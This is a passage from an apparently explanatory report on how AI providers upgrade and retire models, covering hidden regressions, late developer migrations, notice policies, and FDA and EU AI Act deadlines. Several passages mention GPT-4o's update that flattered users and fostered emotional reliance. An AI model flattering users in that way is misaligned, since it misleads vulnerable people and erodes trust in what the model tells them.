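Danger can justify withdrawing a model without notice, as it did for the flattering update, but it is a poor explanation for the removal of GPT-4o without notice in August 2025. OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, but it then offered GPT-4o to subscribers for six more months. In its January notice, it gave low usage and a wish to focus on newer models as its reasons for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI shouldn't have restored the model if it thought it was too dangerous to keep, and otherwise it could have announced the removal in advance.

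Sending sensitive conversations to another model was a possible compromise, since it targeted the situations in which GPT-4o was apparently weakest and left the model available for everything else. Users still resented it. In Wu's collection, 21% of the posts with demands opposed this and similar interference with the model's behaviour. A clear notice when the switch happened might have reduced the resentment, though some people would have objected to any switch.

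Notice alone didn't prevent distress either. Posting peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced, rather than in August, when it had given no warning. By then the movement was better organised, and the second removal looked final. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users prepared by building their own versions of the model. A home-made replacement may lack ChatGPT's protections for people in crisis, so a retirement meant to protect vulnerable users could leave a few of them worse off.

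Lai recommends planned endings, with archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These measures would help people who can adjust with time, but permanent access would also preserve the old model's faults. Nobody has measured how much notice attached users need, because Lai and Wu studied public posts and did not follow individuals after the loss. A provider could learn this by retiring a model in stages, giving groups of users different notice periods, and then asking each group how they were coping. Judging by the April trial, it should ask for answers in words, and ask again some months later.

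## When providers upgrade or retire a model that others depend on

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, people lost a chatbot they liked talking to. Businesses depend on models to run software that sends requests through an API, often thousands a day, and needs answers in a fixed form. An upgrade can break that software even when the new model is better, and a retirement forces customers to upgrade whether or not they have tested the new model.

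### How a better average hides regressions

A benchmark score measures only the net effect of gains and losses, so Norrail, the invented railway, could get a higher total from Arden 4 but worse decisions on season tickets. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives a small example from Qwen, a family of Chinese models. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older version correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey.

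The best-known early evidence is a 2023 study of ChatGPT's models by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts its finding that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Much of the fall came from formatting, because the June version wrapped its code in extra marks that the test couldn't run. The study compared two dated versions, although *Test Before You Deploy* says the fall happened without any version change. A customer who had pinned the March version would therefore have kept its behaviour for as long as OpenAI served it.

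Whether an upgrade improves or worsens results can depend on how a customer uses the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade search results. They replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini without changing the instructions. On one collection of searches, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions. Under another set, which had the model grade each text against a list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

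### Three upgrades measured question by question

A model may answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so a single comparison can't distinguish a regression from chance. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked each question 50 times. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public test items: 500 on graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 on olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH hard) and 300 on following instructions exactly (IFBench). To switch models, they changed only the model's name, as a customer would in a simple upgrade.

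They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test that allowed for the large number of items. To check the method, they randomly shuffled the labels "old" and "new" 1,000 times and repeated the analysis each time. At least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
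|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The third row has the most regressions of any upgrade that raised the average. Of the 300 instruction items, 34 became reliably better, 25 became reliably worse, 167 stayed practically the same, and 74 were too close to call. Each item that improved gained at least 10 successes in 50 attempts, and each that got worse lost at least 10, so the gains total at least 340 and the losses at least 250. Across all 300 items, correct answers rose by 278, from 9,418 to 9,696 out of 15,000, which is the 1.9-point gain in the table. A customer who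 saw only that gain would approve the upgrade without learning that one item in twelve had become clearly less reliable.

In the sixth row, the size of the drop depends on how strictly IFBench is marked. Loose marking forgives small formatting errors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking but only 0.04 points lower under loose marking. After the upgrade, a program that expects an exact format would have failed more often, though a person reading the answers would hardly have noticed the change.

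When Xu and Wu picked one of the repeated runs at random for each item and model, only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across all comparisons appeared as a change from right to wrong. Half of the 175 such changes in the single runs were not reliable regressions. A company that tests each case only once before an upgrade will therefore miss many real regressions and investigate many false ones.

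These rates are probably too high for ordinary work. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and rejected popular ones that had become too easy to be informative. Results on routine refund claims might change less. They also studied only one company's models on public questions, so a customer can reuse their method but can't assume the same percentages.

An upgrade can also change costs. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 36% more tokens (the pieces of text providers charge for) per instruction item than GPT-5.5. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in July 2026 that before launching Sol, his team had looked at average and median usage and had missed cases where usage was much higher. Customers make the same mistake when they rely on benchmark scores.

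### What developers do when a model disappears

Customers can delay an upgrade by pinning the old version, but only until the provider retires it. Kim studied what happens then by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits, which are recorded changes to a program. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". It returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects.

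Most of these didn't clearly concern a retirement. Kim kept a commit only if its message matched a model or service on the providers' official lists and described a move away from it. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models already shut down. Two people then read a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were genuine migrations. The rest included updates to lists of models and moves towards the retired model.

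In the raw data, 72% of the commits came after the shutdown date. Kim's corrected estimate is 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The correction raises the figure because a larger share of the matches before shutdown were false. For example, suppose there are 100 matches, 72 after shutdown and 28 before. If 75% of those after shutdown and 43% of those before are genuine (both rates are invented), 54 genuine migrations came after shutdown and 12 before, so 82% came after.

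The median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Some programs hid the failure in the meantime. One that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog once its model was gone. Experience didn't seem to help much. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of the changes were late at the first retirement and 73% at later ones.

Kim links late changes to short notice. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice before retiring Claude 3 Haiku, and 86% of the changes came late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, and only about 13% of the changes came late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late change by a little over 60%.

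That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the Assistants API was a set of functions for building assistants, not a model. Developers had to rewrite their programs to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead. Without it, the pattern is much weaker. The late share ranged from 79% to 97% for four Claude retirements with about two months' notice, and from 59% to 97% for four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice. Six months' notice may therefore help little more than two months' notice when developers pay no attention until something fails.

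The evidence is also observational, so providers that give longer notice may differ in other ways, such as the kind of customer they attract. The readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs, 45% as planned changes whose messages mention no breakage, and 14% as tidying, so a late change doesn't always mean a broken product. Some projects may have stopped using the model months earlier, and others never changed their code and so don't appear. Many public projects are hobbies, although popular projects migrated no earlier than obscure ones. The 82% figure is good evidence that developers tend to migrate late, but it doesn't show how many businesses suffered an outage.

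### The mass shutdown of 23 October 2026

OpenAI's largest retirement of the year came too late to be included in Kim's data. In April, the company announced that it would shut off older models on 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 model names, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini.

The shutdown went ahead, and four days later Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era* that the models were gone, but gave no figures for broken applications. Only OpenAI can count the requests that failed that day. Kim's results for earlier retirements with six months' notice suggest that many small projects were late again, though this is a prediction rather than a finding. The absence of reports of a major outage suggests that large customers mostly coped, though companies seldom publicize missed deadlines.

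Six of the 17 names were fine-tuned models, copies that customers had trained further on their own examples. To replace one, a customer has to repeat the training on a different model and test the result, as well as change the name. In Kim's data, the median migration of a fine-tuned application added 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for an application that only sent prompts. Customers also have limited time to retrain, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. Even active users can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, less than eleven weeks after the shutdown.

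Customers also had to work out whether the notice applied to them. Digital Matters found a sentence on OpenAI's page saying that retirement did not affect fine-tuned models, but it belonged to notices from 2023. On 6 October a developer on OpenAI's forum asked whether a different notice covered one dated version of GPT-5 mini or the whole family. Retirement dates can also differ between OpenAI and cloud providers. According to an answer on Microsoft's help site, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o retired from Microsoft's standard service on 31 March 2026 and from its other services on 1 October, three weeks before OpenAI's date.

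The next group, which includes GPT-5 and o3, will be shut down on 11 December. For GPT-5 mini, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Terra. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), switching raises the price of a million input tokens from $0.25 to $1 and of a million output tokens from $2 to $5. A customer that sends a billion tokens and receives 100 million each month would pay $1,500 instead of $450. GPT-6 Luna would cost $150, but the customer would have to test whether it is good enough. The recommendation can also change during the notice period. In mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, and by 1 December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol.

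### Notice policies and the case against keeping old versions

The three largest American providers make different promises, which Kim compares. The OpenAI row follows OpenAI's policy as it stood in November.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it; some customers may be able to pay for continued access |
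| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Publishes a date before which it won't retire each active model; keeps the weights of retired models |
| Google | An earliest possible date, published in advance, for generally available models; two weeks for previews | The actual date can be later |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept to its own minimum notice period. On 14 October it gave three months' notice that it would remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were generally available, from the API on 14 January 2027. It gave no safety or compliance reason in its list of retirements. At the end of October a developer complained on OpenAI's forum of a shutdown "without required notice". Unless a contract makes the minimum binding, the provider can shorten it at will, which limits its use to customers planning tests.

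Google avoids sudden failure by redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains. Companies that build on models sometimes do the same for their own customers. When OpenAI retired several GPT-4 versions in March 2026, the automation company Make moved its users to GPT-4.1 and told them that outputs "may vary slightly", according to Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*. GPT-4.1 is now among the models due to be retired in January. Automatic replacement suits a program that summarises newsletters, but for one that decides refunds, an obvious failure may be safer than an untested model answering under the old name.

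Providers have two main reasons for not keeping every version. The first is limited computing capacity. An old model occupies scarce chips even when few people use it, and FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning* acknowledges that running several versions at once strains a provider's infrastructure. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI gave this reason when it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. OpenAI said it generally retires models two generations old because that "frees up compute so more people can use our more capable models". One user replied that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research.

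The other reason is that old models keep their faults. OpenAI introduces its retirements by saying it is launching "safer and more capable models". A provider that serves 20 versions has to check every newly discovered jailbreak against all 20, and a fault in the model itself may be impossible to fix without retraining. This is a strong argument for retiring a model with a serious known danger, but it is weaker as a general rule, because OpenAI also tells developers that they may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown. If a model is safe enough to sell to a customer who pays for dedicated chips, the main objection to keeping it is cost.

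Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little, since only 8% of the migrations that named a destination went to another company's model. But this considers only lost customers, not the chips needed to keep the old model running. Some improvements are nearly free. Kim suggests putting warnings in the model's responses, where the program using it can record them, because an email may go to a contractor who has left. OpenAI now publishes a shutdown date that software can look up automatically. A provider could also switch a model off for an hour several weeks before retiring it, as some software companies do with old services, so that developers who ignore email discover the problem while the old model can still be switched back on.

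Customers can avoid a model's retirement by running one with published weights on their own machines, but they then have to host it and deal with its faults themselves. A provider's policy can't guarantee access, because a customer may be forced to stop using a model for other reasons. The US government, for example, ordered its own agencies to stop using Claude.

### Testing and moving to a new version

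To upgrade safely, a customer needs both versions in service at once, so it has to start well before the retirement date. Norrail can upgrade in five steps.

**Norrail pins its model version.** It uses the dated name of Arden 3 and stores it in one setting, along with the instructions and other options it has tested. In Kim's data, 94% of migrations required code edits because developers had written the model's name into the program. The systems around a pinned model can still change. Chishti and colleagues cite an incident in August 2025 in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with no change visible to customers in the API. Norrail therefore repeats a few tests every week, even when it isn't upgrading.

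To **test on its own cases**, Norrail first writes down what must not get worse and sets a separate limit for each kind of risk. In Chishti and colleagues' example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, every structured output must be valid, and no code may fail a security check. They tried the idea by hand on several Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Results changed more between versions on tasks with a strict output format than on database or login code. The trial was too small to show how often this happens, but it agrees with what Xu and Wu found on IFBench.

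Norrail also runs each case several times. If Arden 4 gets a claim wrong in 20% of runs, ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing the mistake, compared with 20% for a single run. Repeating every case costs money, so it makes sense to repeat the claims where a mistake would do the most harm.

**Both models receive every new claim** for a week or two, but Norrail acts only on Arden 3's answers. Staff read the cases where the two disagree. Running both models doubles the bill, but it covers kinds of claim that the test set lacks. Norrail must make sure that Arden 4 can't take any action in this period, or some passengers will get two refunds.

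Next, Arden 4 decides a few percent of the claims, and clerks check its answers. Problems that appear only after a decision, such as passengers misunderstanding a letter, can then show up while they affect few people.

**Norrail should set the rollback trigger beforehand.** Arden 3 got 6% of the old claims wrong, so Norrail would expect about 30 errors in 500 if Arden 4 were equally good. It could switch back if Arden 4 makes 42 or more. An equally good Arden 4 would have about a 2% chance of setting off a false alarm. If its error rate were really 9%, the trigger would go off about 70% of the time. Without a number fixed in advance, the manager who has promised the upgrade will find reasons to wait for more data, as OpenAI's managers found reasons to trust the good scores of an update that flattered users.

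This trigger would not have caught the season-ticket fault, because Arden 4 made fewer errors in total. Norrail needs a separate error count for season tickets and for any other group where it would not accept worse service for the sake of a better average.

A company could in principle keep both models and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested signals that might predict which answers an update would spoil, such as the new model's confidence or how far its probabilities have moved from the old model's. No signal was consistently the best. Most require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial providers rarely give, and the company can no longer use the old model as a fallback once the provider retires it.

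### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A provider that sends an update to everyone at once loses the protection of updating a small share of users first. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for attacks. The machines crashed and many couldn't restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

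CrowdStrike's later analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between the new file, which used 21 pieces of information, and the program that read it, which supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it accessed a part of memory it shouldn't have touched. Earlier tests had passed because earlier files never made real use of the 21st piece. A fault in the checking software let the new file through.

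As a precaution, many customers had used CrowdStrike's option to stay one or two versions behind on its main program, which is a form of pinning. But the faulty file was a "content" update, which describes new attack methods, and CrowdStrike sent those updates to every machine regardless of the version it ran. AI customers are in a similar position when a provider changes the filters or standing instructions around a pinned model.

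CrowdStrike had a reason to act quickly, since a description of a new attack protects computers only once they receive it. But crashes become apparent within minutes. If the company had first sent the file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, it would have delayed protection for the rest by an hour and broken about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, assuming the same proportion crashed. It has since promised to send content updates in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

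How long a stage should last depends on how long the fault takes to appear. An hour is enough to catch crashes, but the flattery in GPT-4o took days to become obvious, and emotional reliance takes months. A provider can restore the old version of a hosted model centrally, whereas after CrowdStrike's Falcon update technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Retirement removes this option, and every remaining customer loses the model on the same day, much as the Falcon update reached customers all at once.

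### Agreeing changes in advance

American rules let the maker of a medical device agree on future upgrades with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance. Manufacturers normally need the FDA to review any significant change to an approved device, a requirement that suits hip implants better than software that improves with new data. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application each time.

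In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI devices to describe the changes they intend to make and how they will make, test and deliver each one, including the data and pass marks they will use. It also asks them to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. Assessing changes together would have been useful to OpenAI in April 2025, when each change to GPT-4o looked good separately.

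Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner and release the new version, provided that it still finds at least 92% of cases overall and 90% in every listed group of patients. The company could not release a version that finds 95% overall but only 85% in older patients. Teaching the software to diagnose pneumonia as well would change its purpose and require a new review.

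A plan takes work to write and covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. Planning would be especially hard for a device built on another company's language model, because the provider may retire that model before its successor's behaviour is known. The manufacturer could still commit in advance to the tests that any replacement must pass.

General-purpose models fit the scheme less well, since a provider can't list a pass mark for every use its customers have found. But a large customer and a provider could write a smaller version of it into their contract. The customer would supply a fixed set of test cases, and the provider would keep the old model running until the replacement passed them or an agreed final date arrived. Without that date, a customer could force the provider to keep the old model running indefinitely by setting a test that no successor can pass.

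## Deadlines in law: drug reviews and the EU AI Act

The best evidence on how a legal deadline affects safety comes from drug reviews at the FDA, which also lets device makers agree on upgrades in advance. The FDA has reviewed new drugs under deadlines since 1992, and researchers have compared the drugs it approved just before a deadline with the rest. The European Union's AI Act sets a different kind of deadline, the date by which companies must start following safety rules.

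### The clock on drug reviews

For two decades before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees, and in return the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. It had six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that offered a significant improvement or had no satisfactory alternative, and 12 months to review any other. Congress cut the 12 months to 10 in 1997.

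Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why reviewers took these dates seriously. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs out of ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff. Once a review missed its deadline, it could no longer count towards the target, so reviewers had less reason to hurry. Everyone could see a missed deadline immediately, whereas a mistaken approval might take years to come to light.

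The deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the likelihood of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. For other drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened the deadline. Approvals of drugs submitted before 1992 show no such peaks.

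### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

In a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether approvals made just before a deadline were worse. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They then checked which drugs later had problems, such as a withdrawal by the manufacturer for safety reasons or an added black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

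The original article reported that the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a new black-box warning were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). Intervals this wide are a sign that the results depended on a small number of drugs.

The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with Carpenter's data, in which fewer than a third of the drugs fell into the deadline group. The two sides were evidently classifying many drugs differently. Because there were so few safety problems, moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could change the result.

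Carpenter accepted that the FDA had found mistakes but said the agency's own records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He corrected the data and added more recent cases. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

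The correction therefore made the difference smaller but did not remove it. The new percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the deadline group and 11 in the other. These counts give an odds ratio of roughly 3.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 7.9.

### The re-analysis and a second dispute

Carpenter and three other political scientists studied the question again in the 2012 paper, using 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year, the manufacturer's experience, whether the drug had priority, and how many earlier drugs treated the same disease. The intervals in the last column come from the paper's standard errors.

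| Later event | Deadline drugs compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | Odds 3.27 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | Odds 6.92 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (drugs approved since 1996) | About 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form taken off the market | Odds 1.54 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If an ordinary drug has a 5% chance of a later black-box warning, odds 3.27 times as high mean a chance of about 15%. The result in the last row is consistent with no difference, and companies often drop a dosage form simply because it sells badly.

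Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm from rushing came from the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about rushing to finish labels. After 1992 the FDA also sent fewer drugs to its advisory committees before approving them. If this explanation is right, the deadline may have led the FDA to approve useful drugs with poor instructions, not necessarily bad drugs.

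FDA staff disputed these results too. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, found clear errors in the 2012 data and said the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the data and adjusted for those differences, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The FDA has an interest in defending its approvals, but it also knows its records best. A non-significant result in a sample this small doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless.

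The most serious problem is that difficult drugs may take longer to review. Suppose the FDA reviews 100 drugs. Seventy are straightforward, each with a 4% chance of a later safety problem, and 30 are difficult, each with a 16% chance. Reviewers approve 60 of the straightforward drugs early and the other 40 drugs just before the deadline. On average, 13% of the drugs approved just before the deadline would then have safety problems, compared with 4% of those approved early, even if no reviewer had rushed.

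There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The comparison group in Carpenter's studies also includes drugs approved after the deadline, presumably including some of the hardest cases. The 2012 team also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same point in their review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and got similar results.

### Evidence from other researchers

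Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, describes a separate team's study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. The team followed the drugs for a median of almost 12 years and again found that safety problems were more common among those approved near their deadline. Only three of the 123 problems were withdrawals, so the 2012 paper's odds ratio of 6.92 for withdrawals is much less reliable than its odds ratio for warnings.

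Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided the selection problem by looking at calendar dates unrelated to any particular drug. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.6% of their approvals in December, when an even spread would give 8.3%. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian ones in the week before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious side effects. On the measures available, they were no more novel or complicated than other drugs, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to take advantage of lenient periods.

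Reports of side effects are a rough measure, since widely used drugs generate more of them. Still, the pattern suggests that officials hurry to finish pending work even without a legal deadline, so abolishing such deadlines would not eliminate rushing.

*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) gives the best reason to doubt that more time would have helped. Apart from priority status and an existing black-box warning, the easily measured facts in an FDA review mostly didn't predict later safety problems. If the file contains no warning signs, another month of review won't reveal them. However, a hurried discussion of a drug's label is hard to measure, so it could matter without showing up in such a study.

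The FDA's deadlines clearly bunched its approvals. The link between bunching and safety problems is probably real, because it appears in several datasets. But its size is very uncertain, and FDA staff reasonably argue that the link depends on how researchers handle the data. None of these studies shows that the 1992 law did more harm than good. Patients got useful drugs sooner, and the FDA's drug centre more than doubled its staff between 1981 and 2005.

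### What carries over to AI

The incentive to meet the deadline is the part of the drug-review comparison that applies best to AI. A manager who misses an announced launch date has to explain it that week, while the harm from a poor test may never be traced to the test. OpenAI faced this incentive when it tested GPT-4o for a week before launch, although, unlike in drug review, the same company set the date and did the testing. The drug studies also suggest looking for damage in the work left until last. For an AI model, that might be setting restrictions on who can use it and describing its known faults.

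The size of the effect in drug reviews doesn't apply to AI models. Researchers could count withdrawals and warnings for hundreds of drugs reviewed by one agency under one set of rules. There are far fewer frontier models, and nobody keeps a comparable record of their faults. A hosted model such as GPT-4o is also easier to correct than a drug, so a hurried approval does less harm if someone notices the fault.

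FDA drug review and the US executive order of June 2026 also differ in what happens when time runs out. If the FDA misses its target date, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the order, a developer doesn't have to wait for slow testers, so testers who take too long lose any chance to influence the release.

### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act's deadlines set the day from which companies must test and document a system, so postponing them delays safety work and leaves the products on sale. Unlike the FDA's deadlines, they don't limit how long anyone may spend testing.

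The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, migration or access to essential services, and to AI inside regulated products. Among other things, companies must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and arrange human oversight. The original dates below come from William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), and the new high-risk dates from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

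| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
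| New bans on AI-made child abuse material and on intimate images made without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators fixed the original dates in 2024, before anyone had written the technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into tests and procedures. For instance, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and a standard would set out how to measure it. Companies may comply in other ways, but authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard has met the duties that standard covers.

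In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish this work by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they changed their procedures to speed up the work, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026, months after the high-risk duties were due to start.

### For and against postponement

The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for stand-alone systems would have applied six months after standards or similar help became available, and those for products 12 months after. The dates now in the law would have been the latest on which the duties could start to apply.

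Linking the date to the standards would have addressed the original mistake, but companies wouldn't have known the date until shortly before it arrived. Many of the experts who write the standards also work for companies that must follow them, so slow progress could have delayed their employers' obligations. The adopted amendment instead uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but legislators have again had to guess when the standards will be finished.

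According to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*, supporters of the amendment wanted to make the Act easier to apply, cut paperwork and help European companies compete. Making the Act easier to apply is the strongest of these reasons, because a company that has to comply before it knows what the Act requires will either overspend or produce documents that look right but protect nobody.

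The case against the delay is that people whom software ranks for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Some duties hardly depend on a technical standard. An employer could authorise an employee to overrule the software, and a provider could keep logs, without waiting for CEN's standards. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that need agreed measurements. The delay also favours companies that did nothing over those that prepared, and it gives everyone a reason to expect another delay in 2027.

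The lateness of the change made this worse. Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026 but got stuck on the list of regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the delayed duties would have started. Until that summer, a careful company had to pay for preparations that it might not need for more than a year. The transparency duties still began on 2 August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so a company that heard only that the Act had been delayed could have missed them.

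### Article 111 and systems already on the market

Article 111 exempts many older systems from the high-risk duties. A system put on the market before the duties start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. The amendment moved the starting dates, so the cut-off for this exemption also moved, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in products.

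The amendment also settled when a system counts as already on the market. According to Cuatrecasas, at least one unit must have been on the market before the cut-off. Later units of the same type and model are then also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. A company can therefore sell a system to one customer in November 2027 and the same system to a thousand more in 2028, and none of those units will fall under the high-risk duties.

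Such exemptions have a fair purpose, since a company may be unable to rebuild an old system to meet rules that didn't exist when it designed it, and forcing it to withdraw the system could harm users who depend on it. But the Act sets deadlines for other old systems. General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, and high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption for a private company's high-risk system has no end date.

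The Act's preamble treats a significant change as roughly the same as a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An exempt system never had that assessment, so its provider never had to plan changes in advance. A security patch would almost certainly not count as significant, but replacing the system's core language model might.

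### A dated example

Suppose a company called Vesterlund makes software that ranks job applications. Its first version is ready in October 2027, but testers notice that it ranks people with career breaks too low. Fixing this will take until February 2028. Meeting the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would cost €300,000.

If Vesterlund makes its first sale on 15 November 2027, the software is exempt. If it waits for the fix and launches in February, it has to pay the €300,000. The company therefore has a financial reason to release the worse version, unless losing customers over the fault would cost it more than €300,000. It could correct the fault later and stay exempt, but only if the correction is too small to count as a significant change.

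In June 2029 Vesterlund develops a new ranking method that would wrongly reject far fewer people and earn an extra €200,000. Adopting it would end the exemption and Vesterlund would lose €100,000 overall, so it keeps the old method. A rival that launched in January 2028 has already met the duties. Even if assessing the same change costs it €50,000, it gains €150,000 and goes ahead. The exempt company upgrades only when the benefit exceeds the whole cost of compliance, while its rival has to cover only the cost of assessing the change.

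Several things could weaken this effect. Large employers may refuse to buy software that doesn't meet the new rules, and laws on discrimination and data protection apply to Vesterlund whether or not it is exempt. A model provider could also end the exemption by retiring the model that Vesterlund's software uses, since moving to its successor could count as a significant change. Vesterlund could avoid this by using a model with published weights, which it could keep running unchanged, so the exemption would last longest for systems whose models are never upgraded.

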